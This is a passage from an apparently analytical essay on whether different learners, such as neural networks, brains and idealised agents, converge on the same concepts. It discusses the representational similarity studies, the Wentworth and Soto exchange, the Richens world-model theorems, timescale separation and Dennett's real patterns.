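Agreement between networks might also come from how people build them, as Huh and colleagues acknowledged. The simplest check is to compare networks before any training, when their weights are still random. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) did this with 14 language models of different sizes from several families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and averaged the similarity over every pair of models.

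| | CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained models | 0.612 | 0.435 |

The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones on both measures.

All these models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which mixes information from earlier words into later ones, adds the result to a running total and rescales it. Before training, the network's weights are random and it has not learned which differences between prompts matter, but two prompts that share many words still tend to produce similar activity. Two untrained transformers therefore probably agree because they both pass on similarities that were already in the text.

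Shared architecture is therefore another possible explanation for any agreement between trained networks. Usama and Chang go further. They argue that models start out very similar and grow less alike during training, and that the remaining agreement is "the residue of shared architecture and shared data statistics". If they are right, even the score of 0.612 is weak evidence about the world.

Their numbers don't quite establish this. An untrained network might treat "the bank raised its rates" and "the bank raised its flag" as very similar, because they share most of their words. A trained one should put "the bank raised its rates" closer to "lenders now charge more". Training could therefore replace agreement based on wording with agreement based on meaning. Total agreement might fall even though the new kind is far more interesting, and an average score doesn't distinguish the two. A better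 check would be to test whether trained models agree on pairs of sentences that untrained models get wrong.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Usama and Chang report CKA of 0.83 to 0.90 between trained models on sets of easier and harder problems, and they don't explain why this is so much higher than 0.612. If the higher range is the right one, training makes little difference to the similarity, rather than reducing it sharply. In either case, training does not raise CKA much above the level the architecture produces without it. They also found a CKA of zero at the models' input stage and 0.944 in the middle layers, and took this to mean that learned processing creates the agreement, but their untrained models still reached 0.864.

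Usama and Chang also found that the models agreed more on hard problems than on easy ones. Their CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. This counts against the idea that models agree because they have each captured the world accurately, since we would then expect the most agreement on problems they get right. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, which leaves successful models less room to differ, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

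Shared architecture is less of a problem in comparisons with the brain, because a brain isn't a transformer. Training tripled the average encoding score of Raugel and colleagues' largest network, from 0.03 to 0.09. A trained ResNet-50 also predicted activity in the category-selective regions much more accurately than an untrained one with random weights. Architecture accounts for some of the match with the brain, but training clearly adds to it. These results don't show whether what training adds reflects the world or the people who produced the data.

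### The argument from shared human artefacts

Image networks learn from photographs, whose subjects and framing reflect people's interests and habits. Language models learn from text that people wrote about things that interest them, using categories their languages already provide. When both kinds of model end up with something like the concept of a car, the simplest explanation may be that people photograph and write about cars. ImageNet, Wikipedia and the large web crawls all sample what people put on the internet, so they are not independent sources.

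The instruments that record training data also filter it. Ordinary cameras record the narrow band of light that humans can see, and microphones record the frequencies that humans can hear. A species with other senses would build other instruments and collect different records of the same planet. AI systems may therefore be converging on a picture of the world at human scale and as human senses detect it, in which case we shouldn't expect a system trained on very different records to arrive at the same picture.

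Training on a wider range of data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, might lead capable learners to one model of reality, but it can't show what they would learn from records that no human had selected. People chose the resolution of the satellite images, and the medical scans follow the diagnostic categories of human medicine. Adding more data of this kind is still useful because it covers more of the world as people measure it.

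The stronger reply is that human data reflect the structure of the world. People photograph cars because cars exist, and a photographer can choose the angle but not the number of wheels. Human categories also have to be useful for living in the world. A community that couldn't tell edible plants from poisonous ones would not have survived. On this view, we should expect models trained on different human data to learn the same structure, because the data reflect the same world.

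I think shared training data explains why models converge on some concepts, and the structure of the world explains why they converge on others. Every large language model has the concept of a metre, as would any model trained on enough human text, but other cultures measured in cubits or stadia, so nothing in nature favours the metre. A learner that needs to predict how long a journey takes, however, will need something like the concept of distance, whatever its units. Language models will agree about both concepts, and their agreement can't show which one came from the world and which from the people describing it.

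### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the world and the human filter separately. Suppose that they train pairs of image networks with the same design, objective, number of images and type of camera, then test each pair on the same new images. The explanations make different predictions:

| Pair of networks | If the world drives agreement | If human selection drives it | If architecture drives it |
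|---|---|---|---|
| Both learn from people's photographs of one city | High | High | High |
| One learns from people's photographs, the other from cameras placed and triggered at random in the same city | High | Low | High |
| Each learns from a different simulated city, with different objects, photographed according to the same human habits | Low | High | High |
| Neither has any training | Low | Low | High |

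All three explanations are probably partly true, so the real scores would fall somewhere in between, and the size of each drop would be the useful result. The simulated cities would need to differ in ways that matter for prediction. For example, wheels might belong to vehicles in one city and to houses in the other. If networks trained on different cities still agreed as closely as two trained on the same city, the objects they had learned about would be very unlikely to explain the agreement.

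Raugel and colleagues' experiment only partly tests how human choices about data affect convergence. Their satellite images were a random sample of a large archive, so no photographer had picked out the interesting ones, but the images also differed from everyday pictures in viewpoint and resolution. Randomly placed cameras in a single city would avoid those differences, though people would still have built the cameras to record visible light. Scientific instruments that record things people can't perceive would reduce the human influence further.

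Nobody can run the same experiment on text, because all text comes from people or from models that learned from people. The nearest equivalent is to train separate language models on the writings of communities that had little contact with one another, then compare the models one concept at a time. If the agreement comes from the world, the models should still match on the concept of distance but not on the metre.

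## How much does it depend on having the same task or goal?

Communities that never met would still share many goals, because everyone needs to travel, eat and keep warm. If language models trained on their separate writings learned similar concepts of distance, the similarity could come from the world or from these shared needs. A thought experiment isolates the effect of goals by giving two players of a simple game the same world, senses and abilities but rewarding them for different things.

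### One board, two scoring rules

The board is a six-by-six square of cells, each black or white. A player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one cell at a time and can flip the colour of the cell under it. After a million moves the player receives a score, and the game starts again on a new random board. Player A scores a point for every black cell in the top half and every white cell in the bottom half. Player B scores a point for every white cell on the outer rim and every black cell in the inner four-by-four square.

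If both players have to keep their programs short, A will probably form one category for the top half and another for the bottom half, because the single rule "if the cell is in the top half and white, flip it" covers 18 cells. B needs categories for the rim and the inner square instead.

These two divisions are independent. The top half contains 8 of the 16 inner cells and 10 of the 20 rim cells, so knowing which half a cell is in doesn't help predict whether it is on the rim. The players' aims are also unrelated. A board that earns A a perfect 36 earns B only 18, B's average score on a random board.

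However, the game isn't a fair test of the natural abstraction hypothesis. Because the starting board is random, no part of it carries information about any other part, so there is no natural latent for the players to find. If the board instead always started as nine two-by-two blocks, each of a single colour, nine colours would describe the whole starting board. Any player with limited memory would then do well to learn the concept of a block, whatever its scoring rule. A and B would share a concept that describes the board but still have different concepts for what they want to do to it.

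They might also learn each other's concepts if they played on the same board. A would have to predict which cells B was about to flip, and the easiest way to do that is to learn about the rim and the inner square. This only works if B's moves affect A enough to be worth predicting and A has memory to spare.

### Limited memory

A player with unlimited memory needs no categories. It can store two rules for each cell, one for white and one for black. These 72 rules always give a perfect score, but nothing in the program corresponds to a half of the board. Two players with the same goal can therefore have different concepts if only one of them is under pressure to keep its program short.

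Outside the game, too, a learner with enough computing power could predict a gas by simulating every molecule and never use the concept of temperature. Defenders of the hypothesis accept this but say doing without natural abstractions would take exponentially more computing power or data, so nearly all highly capable systems will use them. A learner can also have too little capacity for a concept, just as a tarantula could not learn the concept of Bulgaria from lectures on Bulgarian history.

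Limited memory is also one reason learners might settle on a few distinct concepts instead of a continuum. A third player might have the same rule as A, except that the top left corner should be white. A perfect program for this player needs a special case for the corner. If memory is tight, the player can leave out the special case, use A's categories and still score 35 out of 36. Players with slightly different goals may therefore end up with the same concepts. But this depends on how much the difference matters. If the corner were worth a thousand points, the player would use some of its memory for the special case.

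### Goals that arrive late

The researcher Martín Soto and Wentworth began a conversation by discussing whether pressure is a useful concept to someone who cares about a single particle of gas. Soto asked why we should expect an AI system with unfamiliar goals to share our abstractions if a learner's abstractions depend on its goals.

Wentworth answered that in some environments an agent doesn't find out what it will need to do until late. His example was a board game or video game that reveals how to win only after you have played for a while. Until then you can still gather resources, collect information and build general-purpose tools, which will probably help whatever the winning condition is. Agents in this position should learn many natural abstractions and be able to pick up new ones as they go.

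Suppose a player in the pixel game must prepare its program before it learns whether A's rule or B's will determine its score. It then has to know the right colour for each cell under both rules.

| Region | Cells | Right colour under A's rule | Right colour under B's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half, inner square | 8 | Black | Black |
| Top half, rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Bottom half, inner square | 8 | White | Black |
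| Bottom half, rim | 10 | White | White |

No two rows have the same pair of colours, so the player can't merge any two regions without losing points under one of the rules. The player therefore needs all four regions, and anyone who has all four can work out both A's and B's categories. The player can also start work early, since 18 of the cells should be the same colour under both rules.

With more possible rules, a player needs finer regions. Six well-chosen rules can separate all 36 cells, so a player who had to be ready for all six would again have to store each cell individually. Varied goals therefore push a learner to keep more detail, and only limited memory pushes it to summarise. Convergence on a small set of concepts needs varied goals, limited memory and a world in which some summaries are useful for many goals.

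The formal version of this argument grew out of a theorem that Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. The theorem shows only that some optimal controller always responds to a given state of the system in the same way, which is also true of a controller that takes the same action in every state. People often take the theorem to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. But researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent internal model.

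Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) adds an information bottleneck. The controller receives information early, must compress it into limited memory, and only later learns which of many games it is playing. If the games are varied enough, the smallest memory that allows optimal play in all of them must hold a model of the system. This result, called the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, goes further than the simpler versions, which, according to *a generalization of the good regulator theorem*, reveal nothing about a controller's internal structure.

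Wentworth went further in his reply to Soto, claiming that there are basically no natural abstractions that people can't pick up when they need to. One objection is that many concepts depend on layers of simpler ones, so someone who has never studied physics can't learn what an electron orbital is just by paying attention to it. The world may also contain a huge number of equally good abstractions at many levels of detail, and a learner with limited capacity will acquire only the few that serve its goals. Two agents with different goals may therefore never learn the same concepts, even if both could.

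### Theorems about competent agents

Wentworth's argument concerns an ideal player. Two results by researchers at Google DeepMind instead show what an agent must have learned, given how well it performs.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis or a bet. The decision does not change the other variables that affect its payoff. The agent's goal stays the same, but its circumstances change. Someone may force a variable to take a certain value, shift it by a fixed amount, or choose randomly among such changes with known odds. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions. If it still makes the best possible decision after every such change, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct which variables cause which, and with what probabilities.

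A small example shows how choices can reveal a probability. An insurer earns 1 if a field it covers has a good harvest and loses 3 if the harvest fails, so cover is worth selling only if the chance of failure is below 25%. Suppose the insurer learns that a vandal will destroy the crop with some probability and otherwise leave it alone. If the insurer stops selling cover when that probability passes one in six, it must put the natural chance of failure at 10%, because 1/6 + (5/6 × 10%) = 25%. An insurer that always decides optimally must have this number right. The proof applies the same method to many mixtures of changes, using the point at which the best decision switches.

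The result holds for all but a few finely balanced environments. It also holds approximately for agents that are slightly worse than optimal, though errors in the reconstruction grow in proportion to the shortfall and weak causal links may be missing.

The agent's goal still determines which part of the world it must understand, because the theorem recovers only the variables that have some causal influence on the payoff. For example, a second insurer might cover a ski resort against a bad season. The harvest depends on the weather and the soil, while the resort's revenue depends on the weather and the exchange rate. To cope with every change, both insurers must understand the weather, but the crop insurer can ignore exchange rates and the resort's insurer can ignore soil. The theorem therefore guarantees agreement only on the variables that matter to both.

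In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the goals and hold the environment fixed. The environment has finitely many states, the agent always sees which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent's success rate must be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible agent's. They prove that anyone who can watch such an agent's choices can estimate the chance that any action in any state leads to any particular next state.

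Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. A researcher tells the robot to push the door 100 times and lets it choose whether to aim for at most *r* openings or more than *r*. A competent robot chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 10 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 50. It switches when *r* is around 30, so the researcher can infer the door's probability from the robot's choices, even if its designers never gave it an explicit model of doors.

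The maximum error depends on how deep the agent's goals go and how often it succeeds. For a transition probability *P*, maximum depth *n* and failure rate *δ* relative to the best possible agent, it is

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time, this gives the following limits.

| Maximum goal depth | Error if the agent is at least 90% as successful as possible | Error if it is at least 10% as successful as possible |
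|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An error bound of 0.71 is useless, because a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. But if an agent can handle very long goals, even a poor success rate is evidence that it has learned the environment accurately. In contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can learn anything about the transition probabilities from the choices of an optimal agent that cares only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

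They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error of the recovered probabilities was low and fell with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. The proof also requires competence only at a particular set of *n* goals. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part, and simplifies the goals so that each offers two alternatives.

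These theorems help to fill a gap in Wentworth and Lorell's, which assume that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If two agents can both achieve many long goals in the same environment, their estimates of its transition probabilities must be close to the true values, and so to each other. For goals of depth 1,001, if both agents succeed 90% as often as an optimal agent would, their estimates of any transition probability can differ by at most about 0.05. The agents don't need to pursue the same goals in practice, as long as each could achieve a wide range of them.

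Still, the agents may agree much less than this suggests. An error that is small in absolute terms can be large for a rare event. If a transition happens once in a thousand tries, an agent with goals 101 steps deep and a 90% success rate could overestimate its probability more than fivefold or miss the transition altogether. So two agents could be equally competent even if only one of them had any concept of a rare disaster.

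Varied goals also don't teach an agent everything that varied circumstances do. Suppose a light and a buzzer always come on at the same moment. Unless someone tampers with the wiring, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one triggers the other, because its predictions are the same either way.

More importantly for the hypothesis, Richens and colleagues assume that the states already exist and that the agent can tell them apart. Their method recovers the rules for moving between states, but not how the agent groups those states. In the pixel game, the states are all the possible combinations of board and cursor position, and the rules are that moving shifts the cursor and flipping changes one cell's colour. A and B both know these rules, so in this sense they have the same world model. They differ in which cells they treat alike, which the theorem does not cover. Richens and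 colleagues also claim only that the agent's choices contain the information about the rules, not that the agent uses it to plan or stores it in any particular form.

### Concepts that serve a single goal

Honeybees dance to tell one another where food is. In one subspecies, a bee does a round dance for food within about 10 metres of the hive, a waggle dance for food more than about 40 metres away, and a transitional dance for distances in between. Bees need these categories to collect nectar, but people don't, and no human community would be likely to develop them on its own.

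Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that people easily understand the dance once someone describes it, even though they are very different from bees. This shows that a human mind can hold the concept. But researchers took years to work the dance out, and they did so because they wanted to understand bees. Saying that one learner can acquire another's concept by deliberately studying it is a much weaker claim than saying that both would reach it independently.

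As with the metre, the shared concept is distance, while the 40-metre threshold matters only to bees and people who study them.

Wentworth's late-goal argument explains why learners might share a concept like distance. The argument concerns instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as gathering resources or navigating, that help with many different ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and it can be almost anything. An agent that learned every widely useful concept might therefore still need others to describe its final goals. For example, it is hard to see why anyone would classify animals as kosher without Jewish dietary law or contact with people who keep it.

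However, other people do learn the category if they cook for observant Jews or trade with them. The same thing happens when A and B play on one board. An AI system that has to predict human behaviour would also have a reason to learn concepts that depend on human purposes, such as kosher food and democracy. It is less clear that people would learn an AI system's unusual concepts, particularly if they did not know its goals.

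### Training objectives and neural networks

Most neural networks don't have final goals in this sense, but engineers train each one on some objective, and the effect of that objective is easier to study. Image networks are especially useful for this because their objectives vary widely. A supervised network learns to name the category of each image. A self-supervised network learns without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. An image-text network learns to match images with captions.

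Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 image networks on 23 image datasets, ranging from everyday objects to medical images. They calculated the CKA for every pair of networks on each dataset, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. Across all pairs of datasets, the correlation averaged 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124).

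Ciernik and colleagues measured whether the relationships among networks carry over from one kind of picture to another. A high correlation between the similarity scores on two kinds of picture doesn't mean that the networks have similar representations. If three pairs of networks have CKA scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on everyday photographs but 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2 on medical scans, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every pair agrees less on the scans.

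The training objective affected this consistency more than the networks' architecture or size did. Self-supervised networks were the most consistent, even when compared with networks trained in other ways. Supervised networks were the least consistent, especially when compared with image-text networks. Image-text networks, however, had the representations most similar to one another, whatever their architecture or training data.

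Ciernik and colleagues suspect that networks trained on labels or captions fit their representations too closely to the categories they have learned, so the pattern doesn't hold for pictures without those categories. If so, these networks, like A, have concepts that work well for one scoring rule and badly for others. But the researchers mention other possible explanations, such as their having taken the self-supervised representations from a part of the network that may be further from its final task.

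They also tested a central idea of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks become more alike as they get better at their tasks. On datasets limited to one kind of subject, such as flowers, networks with similar accuracy had similar representations, and no two successful networks were very different. On ImageNet, which covers many subjects, many pairs of networks were accurate but had different representations. The researchers suggest that varied images give networks more ways to succeed, such as using the background as a clue. They conclude that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

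The main weakness of this study is that differences in objective were mixed up with differences in training data. For example, only image-text networks used the largest training sets, and none of those networks had trained on ImageNet. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* by comparing 35 networks that all learned from the same ImageNet pictures. The networks varied in objective and architecture. Some were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and others were transformers.

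Wu and colleagues combined seven similarity measures into one and used it to group the networks. The self-supervised networks clustered together whatever their architecture. Self-supervised ResNets, which are convolutional, were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets. The grouping was imperfect, because networks that learn by filling in hidden patches also grouped with two hybrid designs that combine features of transformers and convolutional networks. Every network was trained on the same pictures, so the training data can't explain why the objective mattered so much.

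RSA alone separated the networks roughly by architecture, and the clear grouping by objective appeared only in the combined measure. The combination method strengthens relationships that several measures agree on and weakens the rest, so it tends to produce sharper groups than the individual measures do.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each measure separates families of networks, using the difference between average similarity within families and between them, divided by the typical spread. RSA, which compares the layout of whole representations, scored 3.95. Linear predictivity, which measures how well a linear formula can predict one network's activity from another's, scored 2.09. This may mean that networks trained on different objectives arrange information differently but keep much of the same information. That would support Wentworth's hypothesis, which is about the information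 a learner keeps and not its layout. However, Wu and colleagues point out that linear predictivity's lower score could also come from limitations of the measure or from the demands of the task.

If different objectives make networks less alike, a shared one might make them more alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested this with networks that predict what will happen next in a simulated environment, such as a maze, a rope or a pile of loose grains. Each system had two parts. A vision network, frozen so that it couldn't learn further, turned each frame into a list of numbers. A predictor, with the same design in every system, then learned to forecast the next frame's numbers from earlier frames and the actions taken.

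They used seven vision networks, six of which were transformers trained with different objectives or at different sizes, and one of which was a ResNet. Their reference was the system with the best and most reliable performance, and they used the mutual nearest-neighbour score to track how closely the other predictors matched it. The predictors attached to transformers mostly grew more like the reference with training. Similarities between the vision networks don't fully explain this, because the predictors usually agreed less than the vision networks did after one round of training, and their agreement then rose again by the tenth. In several cases, a simple learned adapter could also connect part of one predictor to part of another without much loss of planning ability.

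The predictor attached to the ResNet did not converge. It was the weakest system in most of the environments, so it might have learned too poorly to reach the shared solution. But in the maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer systems, and was still the least similar to the reference. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture.

Part of the gap may come from the objective, which the systems did not fully share. Each predictor forecast its own vision network's description of the next frame, so the ResNet and transformer systems were predicting different descriptions of the same event. Having every predictor forecast something outside the vision networks, such as the objects' positions, would show whether a fully shared task closes the gap.

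## Does a concept survive a change of resolution?

Two learners with the same task may end up with different concepts if one sees the world in finer detail. Soto and Wentworth's conversation about gas began with this problem and led them to consider goals that arrive late.

### One particle in a box of gas

Soto argued that pressure is a useful concept only to someone who cares about certain large-scale patterns. Pressure doesn't help a learner locate a single particle, because at any given pressure the particle could be anywhere in the box.

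Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still be a good summary for this learner if it had to predict the particle's later position from earlier measurements of the gas. Collisions magnify every error, as in his box of bouncing balls, so unless the measurements were extremely precise, they soon predict the particle's position no better than pressure, volume and temperature do.

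To forecast the position of a molecule in ordinary air one microsecond ahead, a learner would need starting measurements accurate to more than 10,000 decimal places. The molecule collides roughly seven billion times a second, and each collision multiplies any error in its estimated position at least a hundredfold.

Soto was still right that pressure doesn't help. All the learner knows is that the particle is somewhere in the box, so only the volume matters. Wentworth argued that the three variables leave out nothing that would help, so they can also include things that don't. In his view, learners don't choose which large-scale variables to track, because the limited precision of their observations already singles out pressure, volume and temperature. They can only choose to discard more information. At the extreme, a learner who cares only about the tenth binary digit of the particle's position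 can't predict it at all, and so needs no concepts.

Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that if limited precision selects what goes into the summary, then the summary depends on the observer's instruments, and an observer with different sense organs might have a different summary.

How much he conceded depends on how much instruments can differ. Forecasting the path of a single molecule in ordinary air one microsecond ahead would require measurements to 10,000 decimal places, which no possible observer could make. But a molecule typically travels for more than a tenth of a nanosecond between collisions, so a learner with precise enough instruments could forecast that far ahead by extending the molecule's straight path. That learner would have a use for the position and velocity of single molecules. Which concepts are useful therefore depends on the time between observations as well as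 on their precision.

### Two bits that flip at different speeds

Wentworth and Lorell describe a general pattern of this kind, which they call timescale separation. In a system that changes at random, with the probabilities of the next state depending only on the present one, there may be some number of steps *T* over which part of the state almost certainly stays the same while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled. They expect the part that stays the same to be an approximate natural latent between the starting state and the state *T* steps later.

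Suppose that the system consists of two independent bits, each equally likely to start as 0 or 1. At every step, the fast bit flips with probability 0.01 and the slow bit with probability 0.00001. If a bit flips with probability *p* per step, the chance that it has its original value after *T* steps is

(1 + (1 − 2*p*)^*T*) / 2.

| Steps between observations | Chance that the fast bit has its original value | Chance that the slow bit has its original value | Natural latent |
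|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99999 | Both bits |
| 500 | 0.50002 | 0.995 | The slow bit |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Nothing |

When the two observations are 500 steps apart, the slow bit's starting value is a good natural latent. It mediates almost perfectly between them, and the later state alone leaves only 0.045 bits of uncertainty about it. When they are one step apart, the slow bit alone is a poor latent, because the observations also share 0.92 bits of information through the fast bit.

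Three learners could therefore observe this system perfectly and still form different concepts because they look at different intervals. The one that looks every 500 steps sees the fast bit each time but has no use for it, since the bit's present value doesn't help predict its value at the next look. The translation theorems don't cover comparisons between these learners, because "the state one step later" and "the state 500 steps later" are different observables.

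But the learners don't need exactly the same interval. The slow bit is a natural latent, with errors of at most a tenth of a bit, for any interval between about 100 and 1,300 steps. This range is wide because the fast bit flips a thousand times as often as the slow bit. If their rates were similar, there might be no interval at which the fast bit was noise and the slow bit was still reliable.

At intervals between these ranges, neither including nor omitting the fast bit gives a good natural latent. After 12 steps, the fast bit has its original value 89% of the time, so about half a bit of information about that value remains. Including the fast bit in the latent breaks the redundancy condition by about half a bit, and omitting it breaks the mediation condition by about the same amount.

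### Why coarse observers need so few numbers

Physicists have studied a similar effect in the rules that govern a system. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) models particles that all start at one site in a long row. At each time step, a particle stays put or hops up to three sites left or right. The hopping rule has seven numbers, one for each option. An observer later counts the particles at every site and tries to work out the seven numbers.

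After one step this is easy, because the share of particles at each site is the probability of the corresponding hop. All seven numbers are equally easy to measure, and an observer needs all of them to describe the step.

Very different rules for how particles hop can produce almost the same distribution after many steps. Suppose a seven-way rule gives a probability of 1/7 to staying put and to each hop of one, two or three sites left or right. A five-way rule forbids hops of exactly two sites and gives each remaining option a probability of 1/5. After one step, about ten particles would usually be enough to tell the rules apart, because only the seven-way rule puts any particles two sites from the start. But neither rule makes the particles drift on average, and both have the same average squared hop length, which is 4. After 100 steps, both produce almost the same bell curve, and the share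 of particles at any site differs by less than one in 100,000. An observer would then have to count millions of particles to tell which rule was operating.

Machta and colleagues measured this loss with Fisher information, which measures how much the expected data change when a parameter changes slightly. The more Fisher information the data contain about a parameter, the fewer observations are needed to estimate it. They found that the rule's effects can be ranked, and that the information about each effect grows or shrinks at its own rate over time. Their formula for late times gives the following changes when the number of steps rises a hundredfold.

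| Feature of the rule | What it changes in the crowd | Change in information |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which particles appear or vanish | Total number | 1,000 times more |
| Drift | Position of the centre | 10 times more |
| Diffusion constant | Width | 10 times less |
| Skew | Lopsidedness | 1,000 times less |
| Kurtosis | Shape of the peak and tails | 100,000 times less |

The standard equation for diffusion has only three terms, for particle creation, drift and diffusion. Information about the diffusion constant falls with time, but information about skew and kurtosis falls much faster. The constant can't be zero if the particles move at random, so skew and kurtosis never dominate. In the researchers' example, we can predict how something diffuses through water without knowing the angle between a water molecule's bonds, and we can't infer that angle by watching the diffusion.

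They got a similar result for a model magnet, a 64-by-64 grid of sites that each point up or down, with 13 parameters. They held the magnet at its critical temperature, where it is on the verge of becoming magnetised, and hid more and more of the sites from the observer. Two features stayed easy to measure, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the outside magnetic field. The same model describes a fluid near the point where liquid and gas become indistinguishable, although the two systems are made of different parts.

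This is good evidence that coarse observers of many systems will settle on the same few quantities, even if their instruments differ. Someone who looks after 1,000 steps and someone who looks after 10,000 will both describe the crowd by its number, drift and spread. But Machta and colleagues say that the typical ranking of parameters emerges in both models only when observations are coarse. A follow-up, *Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014), adds that without observations there is no natural way to measure distances between a model's parameter settings. A parameter is important or unimportant only relative to some set of measurements.

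The two-bit example and the hopping example also involve different kinds of simplification. *Invariance before structure* (2026) calls the first state-space compression, in which a learner drops part of the system's current state, and the second parameter-space compression, in which the overall behaviour depends on only a few combinations of the underlying parameters. It links parameter-space compression to the similarity between neural networks with different architectures and random starting points. If that link is right, it explains why networks with very different weights can look alike when described coarsely, but it doesn't show that networks trained on data at different scales would also be alike.

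### Patterns that don't depend on being noticed

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". By this standard, a concept can exist outside the observer's mind even if its usefulness depends on how closely someone looks.

His example is a picture of 900 dots arranged as five black bars on a white background, with some dots changed at random. A full list takes 900 bits, one per dot. If a quarter of the dots are changed, a description of the bars plus a list of exceptions takes about 730 bits, so the bars are a real pattern. If half the dots are changed, the list of exceptions is as long as the full list, and there is no longer a pattern.

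People see the bars easily because human vision is good at detecting edges. Most people would see no pattern in the same dots converted into a string of letters and digits. Dennett thought that creatures with other senses or interests might perceive patterns that people miss, and that these patterns "would be there all along". He borrowed an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which a bird and an anteater both respond to something real, but the bird tracks each insect while the anteater averages over a whole patch of infested ground, so for the anteater "ant" works more like "sand" than like "pebble".

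Dennett's account makes concepts objective but not unique. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but calculates much more for each bet. Both get rich. Dennett sees no grounds for calling one right and the other wrong, because the better choice depends on how much errors and calculations cost. Jones and Brown see the same data at the same resolution, so sharing a resolution doesn't guarantee shared concepts either.

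He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with three neighbours on comes on or stays on, a cell with two keeps its state, and any other cell goes off. One arrangement of five cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks. The cells never move and only switch on and off, but an observer who thinks in gliders can predict what will happen without calculating every cell. These predictions are less reliable than the full calculation, because stray cells can break a glider.

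A large enough arrangement could even be a computer that plays chess against itself. Dennett cites an estimate of about 10^13 cells for such a machine that also copies itself. With cells one millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a haze. An observer who knew that the haze was a chess computer could predict its behaviour by working out a good move, while one who didn't would have to calculate trillions of cells and might never discover the game.

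One objection to Dennett's test is that it counts too many patterns as real. There are infinitely many ways to divide a set of data into pattern and noise, and many of them save a few bits. If all of these patterns are real, then a concept's being real does little to explain why different learners would choose it. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires some patterns to be much more useful than their rivals for the resources they take, across a range of resource limits and purposes.

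### Does what exists depend on scale?

In a 2007 book, the philosophers of science James Ladyman and Don Ross extended Dennett's idea to every science. Ladyman quotes their claim in *Patterns All The Way Up* that ontology "is scale relative in respect of both space and time". An ontology is an account of what exists, so the claim means that gases, tables and species exist only at certain scales. This is stronger than saying that observers at different scales use different concepts.

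For instance, a few particles in a vast empty space are not a gas, and the gas laws don't apply to them. But the best vacuum ever made in a laboratory is denser than the gases that astronomers study. Ladyman concludes that whether a region contains a gas depends on the scale at which someone describes it.

Ladyman and Lorenzetti present scale relativity as part of a realist account of science, which accepts the objects of the special sciences as real rather than invented by people. Ladyman says that the purpose of a description matters, but that the world determines which descriptions work. Some calculations can treat a planet as a single point, but classical mechanics is useless for electrons whatever anyone's purpose. He also expects a real object to show up in several independent kinds of measurement. Some scientists doubted that atoms existed until completely different experiments gave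 the same value for the number of molecules in a standard quantity of matter.

Vague boundaries don't trouble Ladyman much. The number of tectonic plates depends on how geologists define a plate, but they agree on the major ones. This resembles Wentworth's picture of points in clumps, but Ladyman expects each scale to have its own clumps.

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) thinks that real patterns only partly explain how objects at different scales are related. He argues that the explanation also requires treating mathematical structure as more basic than lists of objects. On this view, two learners who study the same system at different scales might agree on how their equations are connected but share few concepts of objects.

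### Learning the concepts of another scale

An AI system trained only on simulations of electrons, or only on maps of galaxies, might settle on a stable set of concepts with no counterpart in everyday human thought. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could accept this and still argue that anyone who looked at electrons or galaxies would find the same concepts.

Moving from a fine scale to a coarse one is easier than the reverse. In the two-bit system, a learner that looks at every step can ignore 499 of every 500 observations and find what the 500-step learner finds. Anyone who knows a hopping rule can calculate its drift and diffusion constant with simple sums. A fine-grained observer can therefore form the coarse concepts if it has enough memory and a reason to do so.

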